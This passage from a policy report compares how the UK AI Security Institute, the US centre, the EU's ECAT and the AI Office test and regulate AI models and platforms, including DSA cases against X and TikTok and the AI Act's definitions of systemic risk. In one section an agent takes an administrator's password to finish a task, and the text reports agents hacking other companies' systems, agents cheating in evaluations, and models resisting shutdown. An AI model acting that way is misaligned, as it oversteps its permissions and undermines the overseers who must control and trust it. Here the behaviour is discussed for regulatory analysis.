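In November 2026, Cavanaugh and Camilleri argued that these events threaten the institute's operating model, which is built around early access. They want the institute to become useful in ways that depend less on the newest models, and they do not propose a law to compel early access. For instance, the institute could maintain Inspect as an industry standard and help set the requirements British testing firms must meet to work on critical infrastructure. The UK's accreditation service could then certify those firms. They also suggest research on verification and on ways to identify AI agents and trace their actions.

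This would partly protect the institute against another interruption, and other countries could adopt much of the work. But it would not replace early testing, which lets a developer change the product before release. The paper also acknowledges that supporting the testing industry would take the institute beyond its present remit and require a political decision.

There is a reasonable case for keeping access voluntary. De Zoete told MPs that the institute's "trusted relationships" allow it to test models that represent jumps in capability across the industry. Working with companies also lets the institute see how they develop their models and gives it a chance to influence their safety decisions. A law could require a company to supply a model, but its engineers might be less willing to discuss problems they only half understand with an organisation that could punish them. Taylor (2026),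 in *The UK's AI Security Institute*, writes that the institute is in a delicate position as calls for regulation grow.

A British law might not have prevented the September dispute either, because the companies are American and the request came from their own government. Britain's main threat would be to restrict sales in the UK, and a developer facing incompatible demands might release its model there later. But goodwill did not prevent the dispute, and a legal duty would at least give a company a reason to resist a request from the US government. The duty would also apply to a developer that withheld a model for commercial reasons.

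A Commons committee has proposed keeping the institute's advisory role and creating legal powers elsewhere. The Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security* summarises the November 2026 report of the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, which asks for an AI Safety and Security Bill in the next parliamentary session. Developers had told the MPs that they would not release unsafe models, but the committee found that companies set different safety thresholds and judge for themselves whether their systems meet them. It listed the lack of statutory access to models among ten weaknesses in British safeguards.

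Under its plan, ministers would decide which risks society should accept, the institute would supply technical evidence, and a new regulator would enforce the rules. The regulator could require independent checks of safety claims, pause dangerous training or testing, and delay or prohibit a model's deployment. Institute staff could then keep working with developers without deciding penalties. The separation would be incomplete, though, because companies would know that the regulator might use what they showed the institute as evidence.

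The government has not committed to this plan. Breese (2026), in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*, reported on 8 October that the government was struggling to agree how far rules should go and which risks they should address. Four days later Narayan promised to "legislate wherever necessary", according to Eastern Eye's *Kanishka Narayan calls for stronger UK cyber defences against AI threats*, and the government said it would examine how to identify and report near misses. At the end of November, Burnham called for international guardrails, including checks by independent experts on how developers manage risks. He asked the companies to be transparent and offered them the institute's help with independent evaluation, which they can still decline.

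## The mandate of the EU Centre for Algorithmic Transparency and its relation to the AI Office

The Commons committee wants one British body to supply technical evidence and another to enforce the rules. The EU already divides the supervision of the largest online platforms in roughly this way, except that both groups work for the European Commission. ECAT's scientists study how a platform behaves, and officials in another department decide whether its owner has broken the Digital Services Act (DSA). The AI Office is responsible for general-purpose models, and since 2 August 2026 it has been able to demand access to a model and fine its provider.

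### ECAT's place in the Commission

ECAT belongs to the Joint Research Centre, but the Directorate-General for Communications Networks, Content and Technology (DG Connect) enforces the DSA. The two departments managed ECAT jointly when it opened, according to SwissCore's *Big Tech algorithms are now under close observation*, and the Joint Research Centre paid for it out of its existing budget. ECAT was due to have 30 to 40 staff by the end of 2023, including data scientists, social scientists and lawyers. At that size it would have less than half the technical staff of the UK institute.

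ECAT has no powers of its own over companies. Sundorph and Pena Fernandez (2024) write in a factsheet that it contributes expertise to supervision, which is exclusively the Commission's role. At ECAT's launch, the Commission said the centre would inspect platforms' systems "whenever required by the Commission", according to IAPP's *European Centre for Algorithmic Transparency opens* (2023).

ECAT has three lines of work, of which assessing and investigating platforms is the closest to enforcement. Its staff inspect and test algorithms and analyse the companies' transparency reports, risk assessments and independent audits, according to Digital Watch's *European Centre for Algorithmic Transparency*. The second is research on systemic risks, which includes evaluating countermeasures and studying the long-term effects of algorithms on society. Much of this concerns recommender systems, the software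 that chooses what a user sees next. The third is networking with universities, civil society, national administrations and industry. In 2026, for example, ECAT was a partner of the European Conference on Algorithmic Fairness in Ghent.

ECAT's research can help investigations. For example, an investigator can use a method developed to measure how quickly a feed narrows to one subject. ECAT publishes its research, but its casework is mostly confidential, so foreign institutes looking for methods to share would learn more from the research. However, ECAT finds out through casework which methods stand up to a company's objections.

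### The DSA powers that ECAT's work supports

Supervision under the Digital Services Act starts with the risk assessments and independent audits the law requires. ECAT's experts help the Commission judge whether these documents match how a service works.

In 2026, for example, the European Commission found that the online marketplace Temu had based its 2024 risk assessment on general information about online shopping instead of evidence about its own service. Investigators compared the assessment with the results of a mystery shopping exercise, in which testers buy goods as ordinary customers would. A very high percentage of the selected chargers failed basic safety tests, and many of the baby toys contained too much of a harmful chemical or had parts that could suffocate a child. The Commission concluded that Temu had seriously underestimated how often customers were likely to come across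 illegal products. It also said that Temu had not properly assessed how the design of its service, including its recommender systems, affected the risk.

Evaluators of frontier models could use the same procedure. They would take the developer's estimate of a risk, measure the risk independently and ask the developer to explain any difference.

If the documents leave questions unanswered, the Commission can send the company a request for information. When it opened proceedings against Booking.com in October 2026, it named further requests, interviews and inspections as possible next steps, according to The Brussels Times' *EU investigates Booking.com for alleged failings in tackling fraud, ad transparency*. During an inspection, the DSA regulator of the country concerned assists the Commission, which can also appoint experts and auditors from national authorities, according to *Putting collective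 intelligence to the enforcement of the Digital Services Act* (2023). With ECAT's help, investigators can examine the company's files and the software that ranks and recommends content.

The DSA also requires platforms to give data to outside researchers who study systemic risks, and ECAT advises on the procedures for this access. In 2024 ECAT publicised a report on how platforms give researchers access to publicly available data. That summer it was also helping DG Connect with delegated acts, the secondary rules in which the Commission fills in the details of a law, according to the *ECAT newsletter* (2024). ECAT's advice can therefore affect what every large platform has to do, even those that the Commission never investigates.

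Outside researchers supply evidence as well as using it. Marc Faddoul directs AI Forensics, a Paris non-profit that collects data from platforms without their cooperation. In the interview *We can have retaliation against us*, he told netzpolitik.org that he was sometimes shocked by how much of the work falls on civil society. He said the institutions struggle to attract people with the right specialist skills and are not at their best with "adversarial" methods such as scraping a site's public content. He doubted that the main problem was the number of officials. Faddoul wants more flexible funding and legal protection for groups like his, so he has an interest in stressing their importance. But the Commission did use outside research in its first case to end in a fine.

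### The case against X, from first questions to fine

That case concerned X, formerly Twitter. The Commission normally keeps its evidence confidential, but this case is well documented. The Republican-led Judiciary Committee of the US House of Representatives released the decision in January 2026, and the Commission published it in May, according to MLex's *X's EU digital services law fine decision published* (2026).

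ECAT's newsletter confirms that it was contributing to DSA investigations while the X investigation was under way. But ECAT's share of the work on X is not publicly documented, and *What the EU's X Decision Reveals About How the DSA Is Enforced* (Fabbri, 2026), a detailed analysis of the case, does not mention ECAT. The case shows what kind of technical evidence the Commission needs.

Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission fined X EUR 120 million for breaching transparency obligations* gives the main dates.

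| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 12 October 2023 | The Commission sends X a request for information |
| 18 December 2023 | It opens a formal investigation |
| 8 May 2024 | It sends a further request for information |
| 12 July 2024 | It sends X its preliminary findings |
| 17 January 2025 | It adds three technical investigatory measures |
| 5 December 2025 | It fines X €120 million |

The Commission found three breaches. One concerned the blue checkmark, which once showed that Twitter had confirmed who owned an account. X kept the design but gave the mark to paying subscribers, including anonymous ones. The Commission calculated that human reviewers spent an average of 53 to 79 seconds on each application, too little to verify an identity, and found the design deceptive.

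X also broke the rule that a large platform must keep a searchable archive of its advertisements. When Commission staff tried the archive, they had to wait 3 minutes and 20 seconds for every report, even an empty one. They traced the delay to the search tool, which made the user's browser check for updates 100 times at two seconds each. A French research institute had found that the archive contained only 58% of the advertisements shown to a sample of French users in 2023 and 2024, and the Commission's research later supported this finding.

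The third breach concerned researchers' access to data. X approved no applications before 26 January 2024, and by May it had rejected 95.8% of them. It rejected some only because the applicants were based outside the EU, although they were studying risks inside it.

The archive test closely resembles the technical tests that ECAT is assigned to do. The testers used the service as a member of the public would, recorded what happened and worked out why. Fabbri notes that outside researchers could, in principle, reproduce most of the results without confidential information. He therefore doubts that the Commission is so secretive about its cases because it needs to protect business secrets. If the Commission published its test methods, platforms could check themselves before an investigation, and foreign agencies could adapt the tests. But a platform might learn to pass a known test without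 fixing the underlying problem, which is a reason to withhold some details.

The Commission called X's infringements "self-explanatory". Harm caused by a recommender system is harder to prove, and Fabbri expects such cases to need investigative tools that the Commission did not use against X. In February 2026, the Commission preliminarily found that TikTok's design is addictive. To reach that finding, it analysed risk assessments and internal data, reviewed scientific research and interviewed specialists in fields such as behavioural addiction, according to its *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s addictive design*.

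On 6 November 2026 the Commission went further and accused TikTok of letting its "For You" feed draw people into "rabbit holes" of videos about sadness, self-harm and body image. Martin (2026), in *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful ‘rabbit holes’*, reports that TikTok had identified some of these problems in its own risk assessments, but the investigators concluded that it had not analysed them properly or introduced suitable safeguards. TikTok can contest these preliminary findings before the Commission decides on a fine of up to 6% of global annual revenue. ECAT's research on recommender systems is directly relevant to such cases.

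A fine may not end a case. In July 2026 the Commission fined the marketplace AliExpress €550 million, more than a year after making a set of the company's promises legally binding. AliExpress then has to submit a plan to fix the breaches. Cyprus Mail's *EU fines AliExpress €550 million over DSA breaches* (2026) reports that the European Board for Digital Services has a month to give its opinion on the plan, and the Commission has another month to decide. The Commission had opened proceedings in March 2024, 28 months before the fine. The X case took almost 26 months from the first request for information.

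### The AI Office's powers over models

An investigation of that length would be too slow for a frontier model, because the developer may replace the model within months. The AI Office has so far relied on talks with developers. The Commission created the office inside DG Connect in 2024, so the staff who supervise models and those who enforce the DSA work in the same department.

The AI Act's duties for providers of general-purpose models have applied since August 2025. Every provider must document its model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. Providers of the most advanced models must also notify the Commission of these models and assess and reduce their "systemic risks", a term the AI Act defines differently from the DSA. For the first year the AI Office could only engage with companies informally, as Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office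 Actually Have?* explains.

Since 2 August 2026 the Commission, acting through the AI Office, has been able to request information, request access to a model for evaluation and require a provider to reduce a risk. It can impose fines of up to 3% of global annual turnover. It can also ask a provider to restrict a model's availability, withdraw it from the market or recall it.

The AI Office intends to hold "technical compliance dialogues" with providers before using its enforcement powers. The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* calls these dialogues the office's "first tool of choice". They cover how a provider assesses and reduces the risks of its models. The office began them in the year before it gained its powers and said they would continue, perhaps more intensively. It may use its formal powers if the dialogues are not enough, but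 by early December 2026 there was no public sign that it had done so. *AI giants get compliance warning as key EU AI Act enforcement starts* (Borak, 2026) reported an expectation that the office would begin with problems common to all providers, such as safety and security.

The AI Office has good reasons to begin with talks. A developer can change a model or its safeguards in weeks, and the UK institute director's argument for trusted relationships applies here too. Unlike the institute, the office can fall back on legal powers if a company stops cooperating. During talks, however, outsiders cannot tell what the office has asked for or what a provider has agreed to change. From a published decision like the one on X, every other company can learn how the regulator reads the law. Lawfare argued that the office's choices in its first months would affect whether providers treat the EU's Code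 of Practice as a serious compliance framework or a "voluntary gesture".

According to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026), employees can now report possible violations to the office securely, and companies that build products on someone else's model can report its provider. Individuals and businesses can also complain about AI systems that the office supervises.

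The AI Office can seek technical advice from a scientific panel of 60 independent experts, who also support the national authorities. The Office's lead scientific adviser, the Oxford computer scientist Alessandro Abate, helps with testing and evaluating models.

### When a model is built into a platform

The two laws overlap when a platform contains its own AI model. In January 2026 the Commission opened a DSA investigation into X over its built-in AI tool, Grok, after manipulated sexually explicit images and possible child sexual abuse material appeared on the platform (Help Net Security, *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope*, 2026). The AI Office could not yet use its enforcement powers over general-purpose models, so the DSA was the stronger instrument.

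A set of amendments to the AI Act, known as the Omnibus, has since given the AI Office sole power to enforce the Act for AI systems that are part of a designated very large platform or search engine, or that themselves qualify as one, under the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026). The amendments entered into force on 27 July 2026, and the AI Office's new responsibilities began on 2 August, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation introducing AI Office's exclusive competence*.

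The AI Office is also responsible for AI systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, or on one from another company in the same group. Exceptions include systems that law enforcement authorities provide and products that fall under certain EU safety laws. National authorities supervise most other systems. They also remain responsible for outside businesses that use a system the AI Office supervises. For example, a shop that used a platform's AI tool to write advertisements would answer to its national authority for how it used the tool, while the platform would answer to the AI Office.

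The Omnibus does not take the DSA away from the officials who already enforce it. A case like Grok would therefore divide as follows.

| What the Commission examines | Law | Who is responsible |
|---|---|---|
| How the platform handles the risks of the AI tool, including the spread of its images | DSA | DSA enforcement staff, with technical support from ECAT |
| Whether the AI tool breaks a ban or another rule for AI systems | AI Act | AI Office |
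| Whether the provider of the underlying model meets its duties | AI Act | AI Office |

The preamble to the Omnibus calls the DSA's risk assessment, countermeasures and audit the "first point of entry" for assessing an AI system inside a platform. For Grok, DSA officials would begin by reading X's own assessment of the risks, which ECAT could help them check. The officials may ask the AI Office for its opinion, for example on whether the AI Act prohibits the system. The AI Office can still open its own investigation.

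The same amendments introduced a ban relevant to Grok. Since 2 December 2026, companies may not put a system on the EU market if it is made to create realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. The ban also covers a system made for other purposes if such images are a foreseeable and reproducible result and the provider lacks reasonable safeguards. A tester would have to try repeatedly to produce the images, including with known ways around the safeguards. An investigator examining the same product under the DSA would also want to know how the platform's feed spreads them.

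According to the regulation's preamble, officials may use information obtained under the DSA to enforce the AI Act, or the reverse, only if the company agrees. Under one of its articles, information that the AI Office collects with its powers over AI systems may also be used only for the purposes of the AI Act. If an ECAT expert on a DSA inspection found records showing how often Grok produced illegal images, the AI Office could not use them against X without X's consent.

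This restriction probably only delays the AI Office, because the office can ask for the records itself. The Omnibus allows it to order access to an AI system and explanations of how it works, and to make a company keep its data. Its officials can enter business premises in the EU, copy records and question staff. If a company refuses to comply, the office can impose penalties of up to 5% of the company's average daily income or turnover for each day of delay. The restriction also protects companies, because an answer given in one investigation does not automatically become evidence in another. For the same reason, the authorities must take earlier fines for the same conduct into account.

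The barrier applies to information about a particular company, so it should not prevent ECAT and the AI Office from agreeing on general methods, such as how many times a tester should try to bypass a safeguard before deciding that it works. Both could use this guidance and share it with the US and UK institutes without disclosing confidential data.

The arrangement may change again. On 4 December 2026 the Commission invited evidence for an evaluation of the DSA, which will cover how the act interacts with other EU laws. The Commission aims to finish the evaluation by November 2027, according to The Brussels Times' *EU seeks public input on key digital law amid mixed outcomes* (2026).

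### Pace and resources

The AI Office gained its enforcement powers days after the first reported case of an AI agent carrying out an unexpected cyber operation on its own, according to Soares's *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (2026). The European Data Protection Board and the EU Agency for Fundamental Rights have both called for strong enforcement, according to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). Critics of the office's pace can point out that the most advanced models had been subject to legal duties for a year before the office could punish violations.

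The Commission replies that it did not waste the year. It says that most of the relevant providers signed the Code of Practice and began to apply it, that its dialogues aimed to improve their practices, and that the AI Office built the structures and skills needed to use its powers. This is plausible, but the Commission has published no case or account of a changed safeguard that would let outsiders judge it.

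The Omnibus enlarged the AI Office's workload. Evidently to keep staffing from falling behind, the preamble says that the Commission should give the office adequate resources, including enough permanent staff with technical expertise, to work "within reasonable timeframes". The binding article also requires adequate resources, but "without prejudice to the budgetary procedure", so the money still depends on the EU's normal budget negotiations. The office can recover its enforcement costs from a company that has broken the rules on AI systems, but only after a successful case, so this income could not pay in advance for the evaluators needed to build the case.

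The AI Office must also respond to requests from national authorities that have good reason to suspect a violation by a system it supervises. It has up to four months to say whether it will act. The Commission has stressed that enforcement also depends on member states appointing their own authorities and giving them enough resources.

### The plan to test models for cyber risks by 2027

The power to request a model is of limited use without people and equipment to test it. In July 2026 the Commission published an action plan on cybersecurity and AI that addresses part of this problem. The Brussels Times reported that the Commission will invite bids to establish an EU capacity to evaluate advanced models for cybersecurity, and expects it to be working in 2027. The capacity is meant to support the AI Office by strengthening third-party assessments of models' capabilities and risks.

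This would bring the EU closer to doing the kind of testing that the US centre and the UK institute already do. Providers of advanced models have to evaluate them before placing them on the EU market, and an independent European tester could check their results, much as the mystery shoppers checked Temu's account of its risks. Until 2027 the AI Office will have to rely more on the providers' own evaluations and on any testing it can arrange with its current staff and outside experts.

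Under the plan, the Joint Research Centre (ECAT's parent) and ENISA (the EU's cybersecurity agency) will also create a secure platform for testing AI in simulated environments. The platform is meant to help organisations in sectors such as energy, health and finance use AI safely for their own defence, so its purpose differs from that of the evaluation capacity for the AI Office. ENISA and the Commission will also set conditions under which public bodies and companies can access advanced AI for cybersecurity work.

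The Joint Research Centre will then employ people who examine platform algorithms and people who test AI in simulated cyber-attacks. The Commission has not announced a role for ECAT in the cyber work, but the two groups could compare methods more easily than if they worked in separate institutions.

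## What each system counts as an AI risk

Testers can compare results only if they look for the same dangers, and the four public bodies described so far do not. The US centre and the UK institute work from descriptions of risk that ministers and officials wrote and can change. ECAT and the AI Office work from EU law, where the term "systemic risk" has different meanings in the Digital Services Act (DSA) and the AI Act.

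### The American and British lists

According to its page at NIST, the US centre is to focus on "demonstrable risks" to national security from the capabilities of AI systems, so it starts with what a model can do. The harm also has to matter to the nation, which rules out most injuries to individuals, such as a chatbot talking one customer into a bad loan.

Neither that page nor the U.S. Department of Commerce statement of 2025 defines "demonstrable". The word could mean that the harm has already happened, or only that a tester can show that a model has a dangerous ability. The second reading fits the centre's work on biosecurity better, because such testing aims to find the ability before anyone uses it in an attack. On this reading, the word sets a standard of evidence, not a minimum probability. A tester who gets a model to break into a copy of a bank's network has demonstrated a risk,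 even if few criminals would try the same thing.

Earlier American guidance was a little broader. A draft guideline that NIST wrote under President Biden's executive order covered the deliberate misuse of foundation models to harm "public safety or national security". It named radiological and nuclear weapons as well as chemical and biological ones. The centre's present tasks do not mention public safety.

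The British list is longer and is not defined in law. Besides weapons and cyber-attacks, Kyle's 2025 letter included fraud and child sexual abuse, which harm individuals, so the UK can treat a risk as serious even if it doesn't threaten the state. Most of the institute's work examines AI capabilities, but its research on persuasion measures effects on people.

The UK institute must also study dangers that nobody has yet demonstrated, because its 2023 founding paper gave its mission as minimising surprise from rapid and unexpected advances in AI. The paper included biased outputs among the effects on society that the institute would evaluate, but the government dropped bias from the institute's focus in 2025.

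### Two meanings of "systemic risk" in EU law

Under the DSA, designation depends first on a service's number of users. Article 33 of the adopted text published by the Council of the EU removes the designation from a service that stays below 45 million monthly users in the EU for a full year. The European Board for Digital Services' *Report on systemic risks and mitigations* (2026) explains that the duties cover the services with the widest reach because these have the most potential to affect people.

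Article 34 does not define "systemic risk" in the abstract. It names four groups of risk that every designated service must assess:

- the spread of illegal content;
- negative effects on fundamental rights, including privacy, free expression, media pluralism, non-discrimination, children's rights and consumer protection;
- negative effects on civic discourse, elections and public security;
- negative effects relating to gender-based violence, public health and minors, and serious consequences for a person's physical or mental well-being.

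The list is a minimum, since the provider has to assess "any systemic risks" in the EU that come from the design, functioning or use of its service. A feed that works as intended can create such a risk, and so can a network of fake accounts that abuses it. The last three groups cover both "actual or foreseeable" effects. Providers must consider a risk's severity and probability, but Article 34 sets no threshold for either.

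The AI Act starts from the model. The Council of the EU's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) defines systemic risk in Article 3(65), and a risk has to meet three conditions:

1. It is specific to "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced general-purpose models.
2. It has a significant impact on the EU market, either because of the model's reach or because of actual or reasonably foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole.
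3. It can spread at scale along the value chain, the series of companies that build on one another's products.

If 500 companies built customer-service software on one model, and a certain phrase made the model reveal private data, the weakness would reach all 500 products at once. The third condition describes this kind of spread. The same weakness in one company's own small model would not meet the condition.

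Capabilities are hard to measure in advance, so the Act as adopted also uses training compute, the amount of calculation used to train a model. It presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six operations for each parameter and each token (a word or fragment of a word). A model with 100 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens would therefore need about 9 × 10^24 operations, just below the threshold. With 120 billion parameters, it would need about 1.08 × 10^25 and exceed the threshold. The two models might be equally dangerous, so the threshold works only as a first filter. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk, and the provider of a model above it can argue that the model poses no such risk.

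The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) turns this definition into something a developer can test. Its safety and security chapter names four risks that providers of the most advanced models must always consider:

- helping people cause chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks or accidents;
- helping people carry out cyber-attacks;
- loss of control, when people can no longer reliably direct, change or shut down a model;
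- harmful manipulation of large populations or of people who make important decisions.

Providers also have to look for other systemic risks, such as risks to public mental health or democratic processes. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, called the chapter the clearest account so far of how the EU expects developers to test and secure frontier models.

| Notion of risk | What triggers attention | Whose harm counts | How likely the harm must be | Risks named |
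|---|---|---|---|---|
| US centre: demonstrable risks to national security | A model's capability | The United States as a nation | No stated probability, but testers should be able to show the risk | Cybersecurity, biosecurity, chemical weapons |
| UK institute: serious risks with security implications | A capability or behaviour; sometimes a measured effect on people | The state and the public, including individual victims of crime | No stated threshold; includes risks that nobody has yet shown | Chemical and biological weapons, cyber-attacks, fraud, child sexual abuse material; its research adds loss of control and persuasion |
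| DSA: systemic risk | 45 million monthly users in the EU, then the effects of the service | People in the EU, and public life there | Actual or foreseeable; the provider weighs probability and severity | Illegal content, fundamental rights, elections and public security, health and minors |
| AI Act: systemic risk | High-impact capabilities, presumed above 10^25 operations of training compute | The EU market, the public and society as a whole | Actual or reasonably foreseeable, and able to spread at scale | In the Code: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks; cyber offence; loss of control; harmful manipulation |

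### A pathogen and a video feed

Suppose a test suggests that a new general-purpose model can guide a person with no laboratory training through growing a dangerous virus. The US centre would treat this as a biosecurity risk and the UK institute as a biological weapons risk. The AI Office would treat it as a risk under the Code of Practice, which covers models that make biological attacks much easier for people without expertise. ECAT would normally have no part in the case unless a designated platform or search engine spread the instructions, because the DSA covers public health and public security.

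The three bodies that deal with models would still disagree about some related cases. A specialised model that designs proteins, but cannot hold a conversation or write software, is probably not a general-purpose model, in which case the AI Act's definition of systemic risk would not apply to it, however dangerous the proteins. The US centre's task list does not limit it to general-purpose models, and its staff already test how well models design biological molecules. The Code covers accidents, such as a student releasing a pathogen by mistake with a model's help, whereas the NIST draft on misuse dealt only with people who mean to cause harm.

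The division is almost reversed for a recommender system that pushes self-harm videos to teenagers. It has no dangerous capability as the US centre or the UK institute uses the term, and a laboratory test of the software alone might find nothing wrong, because the harm appears when particular users watch one video after another. Article 34 names minors and mental well-being, and it requires providers to consider how their recommender systems affect each risk. The case therefore falls to the officials who enforce the DSA, with ECAT's support, as the Commission's accusations against TikTok show. European regulators also covered mental health and the protection of minors in their first overview of systemic risks on large services, according to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *Digital Services Act report lays out landscape of systemic risks online*.

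If the platform had only 30 million EU users, Article 34 would not apply, even if its feed harmed each teenager more. The DSA's general rules would still apply, and national authorities would enforce them.

The AI Office might also have a small role. The EU AI Act's *Article 3 Definitions* (2024) defines AI systems to include those that produce recommendations, so the office could ask whether the feed breaks one of the Act's bans, such as the one on exploiting people's vulnerability due to age. But a video recommender is not a general-purpose model and cannot pose a systemic risk as the Act defines it. In Britain the case would go to Ofcom, which enforces the Online Safety Act's rules on keeping self-harm content away from children. If the US centre and the UK institute wrote a joint paper with ECAT on such feeds, they would be writing about systems for which neither of them is responsible.

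### A chatbot inside a search engine

When a company builds a chatbot into a designated search engine, both EU meanings of systemic risk can apply. According to the EU AI Act's *Recital 118*, the company manages the chatbot's risks under the DSA. The authorities should then presume that it has met the corresponding duties in the AI Act, unless "significant systemic risks" that the DSA does not cover emerge in the model.

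If the chatbot told voters that an open polling station had closed, the case would clearly belong under the DSA. The company would have to assess the search engine's effect on elections, and ECAT could help the Commission test how often the error occurred. If the chatbot instead helped a user break into a hospital's computers, the company could argue that "public security" in Article 34 covers this and that the presumption therefore holds. The AI Office could answer that a DSA assessment examines the search service, whereas the danger lies in the model, which the company may also sell to software developers who have nothing to do with search.

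The AI Office's argument seems stronger for the most capable models, because an assessment of a search engine would not normally cover whether someone could steal the model or whether it might resist being shut down. Recital 118 also cannot settle the matter alone. According to *The 47 recitals of the Digital Omnibus on AI*, recitals are not binding by themselves, although authorities and courts use them to interpret the articles. Even when the DSA is the first step, the AI Office can open its own investigation.

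A chatbot can also be a search engine in its own right. The EU AI Act's *Recital 119* gives the example of an online chatbot that searches, in principle, all websites and combines the results with its existing knowledge in a single answer. The European Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine on 31 August 2026, and OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply with the additional duties (*Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*). Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) report in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* that 159.1 million people in the EU use ChatGPT's search function, about three and a half times the threshold for designation.

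Many ChatGPT conversations involve no web search, and it is unclear how far the designation applies to them. The Commission calls ChatGPT a "hybrid service". Vermeulen and Lemoine note that the decision does not appear to separate ChatGPT's functions, and they compare it with the designation of Snapchat, which covered the social network but not the messaging service. They see a case for treating the chat function as a "related system" under Article 34, which would include it in OpenAI's risk assessment.

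The answer matters for a teenager who confides in ChatGPT about self-harm and never triggers a search. If chat is a related system, the DSA requires OpenAI to assess the risk to that teenager's mental well-being. If not, the assessment might cover only answers that draw on the web. Business Standard's *EU classifies ChatGPT as 'Very Large Online Search Engine' under DSA* reports that the Commission has said its investigative powers extend to the functions behind ChatGPT and related systems "where applicable", which does not settle whether chat counts as a related system.

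The designation also covers harms that evaluators of frontier models would probably not look for. If a chatbot summarises the news, readers may stop visiting the newspapers that reported it, which could reduce media pluralism, one of the rights listed in Article 34. Vermeulen and Lemoine report that the research group AlgorithmWatch is already using the DSA's rules on data access to study whether Google's AI Overviews have this effect. OpenAI will also have to consider how it selects and presents advertisements in ChatGPT. The US centre and the UK institute could test the same underlying model for cyber and biological capabilities without examining its effect on newspapers or ChatGPT's advertising.

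### An agent that goes beyond its instructions

Suppose a company asks an AI agent to speed up a database, and the agent takes an administrator's password from another system to do it. Nobody has misused the agent, so definitions of AI risk that require a malicious user would not cover this case. The UK institute would consider it within its remit, because its research covers alignment and control.

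The AI Office would start from the Code of Practice's category of loss of control. A single stolen password would hardly have a significant impact on the EU market, but a tendency to take such shortcuts in the model behind the agent could meet the AI Act's conditions if thousands of companies use that model. The office would therefore focus less on the one incident than on how often the model takes such shortcuts and how many products contain it.

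The US centre's position is the least certain. Its task list mentions "covert, malicious behavior" only in adversaries' systems and does not mention misbehavior by American agents. But the incident is a breach of computer security, which the centre covers. The centre has also published a research blog post on how agents cheat in evaluations and guidance on incidents during training and testing.

This kind of risk has become easier to demonstrate. OpenAI and Anthropic reported in 2026 that their agents had hacked into other companies' systems, according to Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force*. AI companies then said in an accord with the White House that they would work to ensure that their tools do not "hack or access technical systems in unintended ways". President Trump has dismissed warnings about loss of control, but the accord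 treats one form of it as a practical security problem. The US centre's mandate would less clearly cover an agent that misled its own user without hacking into any system.

ECAT would become involved only through a designated service. If the agent opened thousands of fake accounts on one to promote a product, Article 34 would require the platform to assess this as "automated exploitation" of its service. The Commission would then examine how well the platform resists such agents, but not why the agent behaved as it did.

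### What the definitions share, and the dispute over the American list

The US centre, the UK institute and the Code of Practice overlap most clearly on cyber, biological and chemical misuse. All three name these risks and start from what a model enables a person to do. A shared description of, for example, the help a novice would need to make a toxin could serve all three without any change to their mandates.

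There is more agreement on loss of control than is apparent from the official texts, because the US centre can address much of it through cybersecurity. The UK institute and the EU overlap partly on persuasion. Only the EU definitions cover discrimination, media pluralism, consumer protection and gender-based violence. American and British authorities may deal with these issues under other laws, but they would not normally send the US centre or the UK institute to discuss them.

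People disagree about whether the American list is sensibly focused or too narrow. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security wanted the government to require the US centre to put biosecurity risks first, and it praised the biosecurity provision in the AI Action Plan. The case for a short list is largely practical. With about $10 million a year and few specialists, the centre cannot study every effect of AI on society, and a mistake about biological weapons could kill far more people than most other mistakes. Other laboratories can also check findings about biological weapons capabilities more easily than a judgement about civic discourse.

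Supporters can also argue that the centre has kept the most valuable part of its earlier work. MacKenzie's *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, published by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, quotes a statement describing the 2025 reform as a continuation of the institute's core mission.

Carvao (2025) sees the same reform as a shift from long-term risk and public accountability to innovation, speed and global competitiveness. Toh's later criticism is separate and concerns harms that are already happening, such as those to privacy and civil rights. A longer list of present harms would address Toh's criticism but not the dangers that might appear only in more capable models.

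Because its resources are limited, the US centre can reasonably leave recommender feeds and discrimination to another agency, provided that agency has the staff and powers to deal with them. Limited resources are a weaker reason to wait for a new danger to be demonstrated before studying it, because somebody has to design the test that would demonstrate it. The centre's list of risks is open-ended, so its staff can already do some of this work. But when money is short, managers will find it easier to defend work on a listed risk than on an unlisted one.

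## Existing guidance on identifying and managing risk, compared step by step

The safety and security chapter of the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI models contains the most detailed public instructions for managing the risks of a frontier model. It covers the process from first listing the dangers to reporting accidents. American and British documents give voluntary advice on parts of this process, and two of the main American ones are still drafts.

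### The documents and who wrote them

The broadest American text is the *AI Risk Management Framework 1.0* (2023), which NIST, the US centre's parent, published before the centre existed. It is meant for any organisation and any AI system, and divides risk management into four functions, "govern", "map", "measure" and "manage". The OECD's *NIST AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) describes it as voluntary and non-binding. In July 2025 the White House told NIST to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion, and NIST was still working on the revision in August 2026. NIST is also preparing a version for operators of critical infrastructure, according to the project's web page, *AI Risk Management Framework*.

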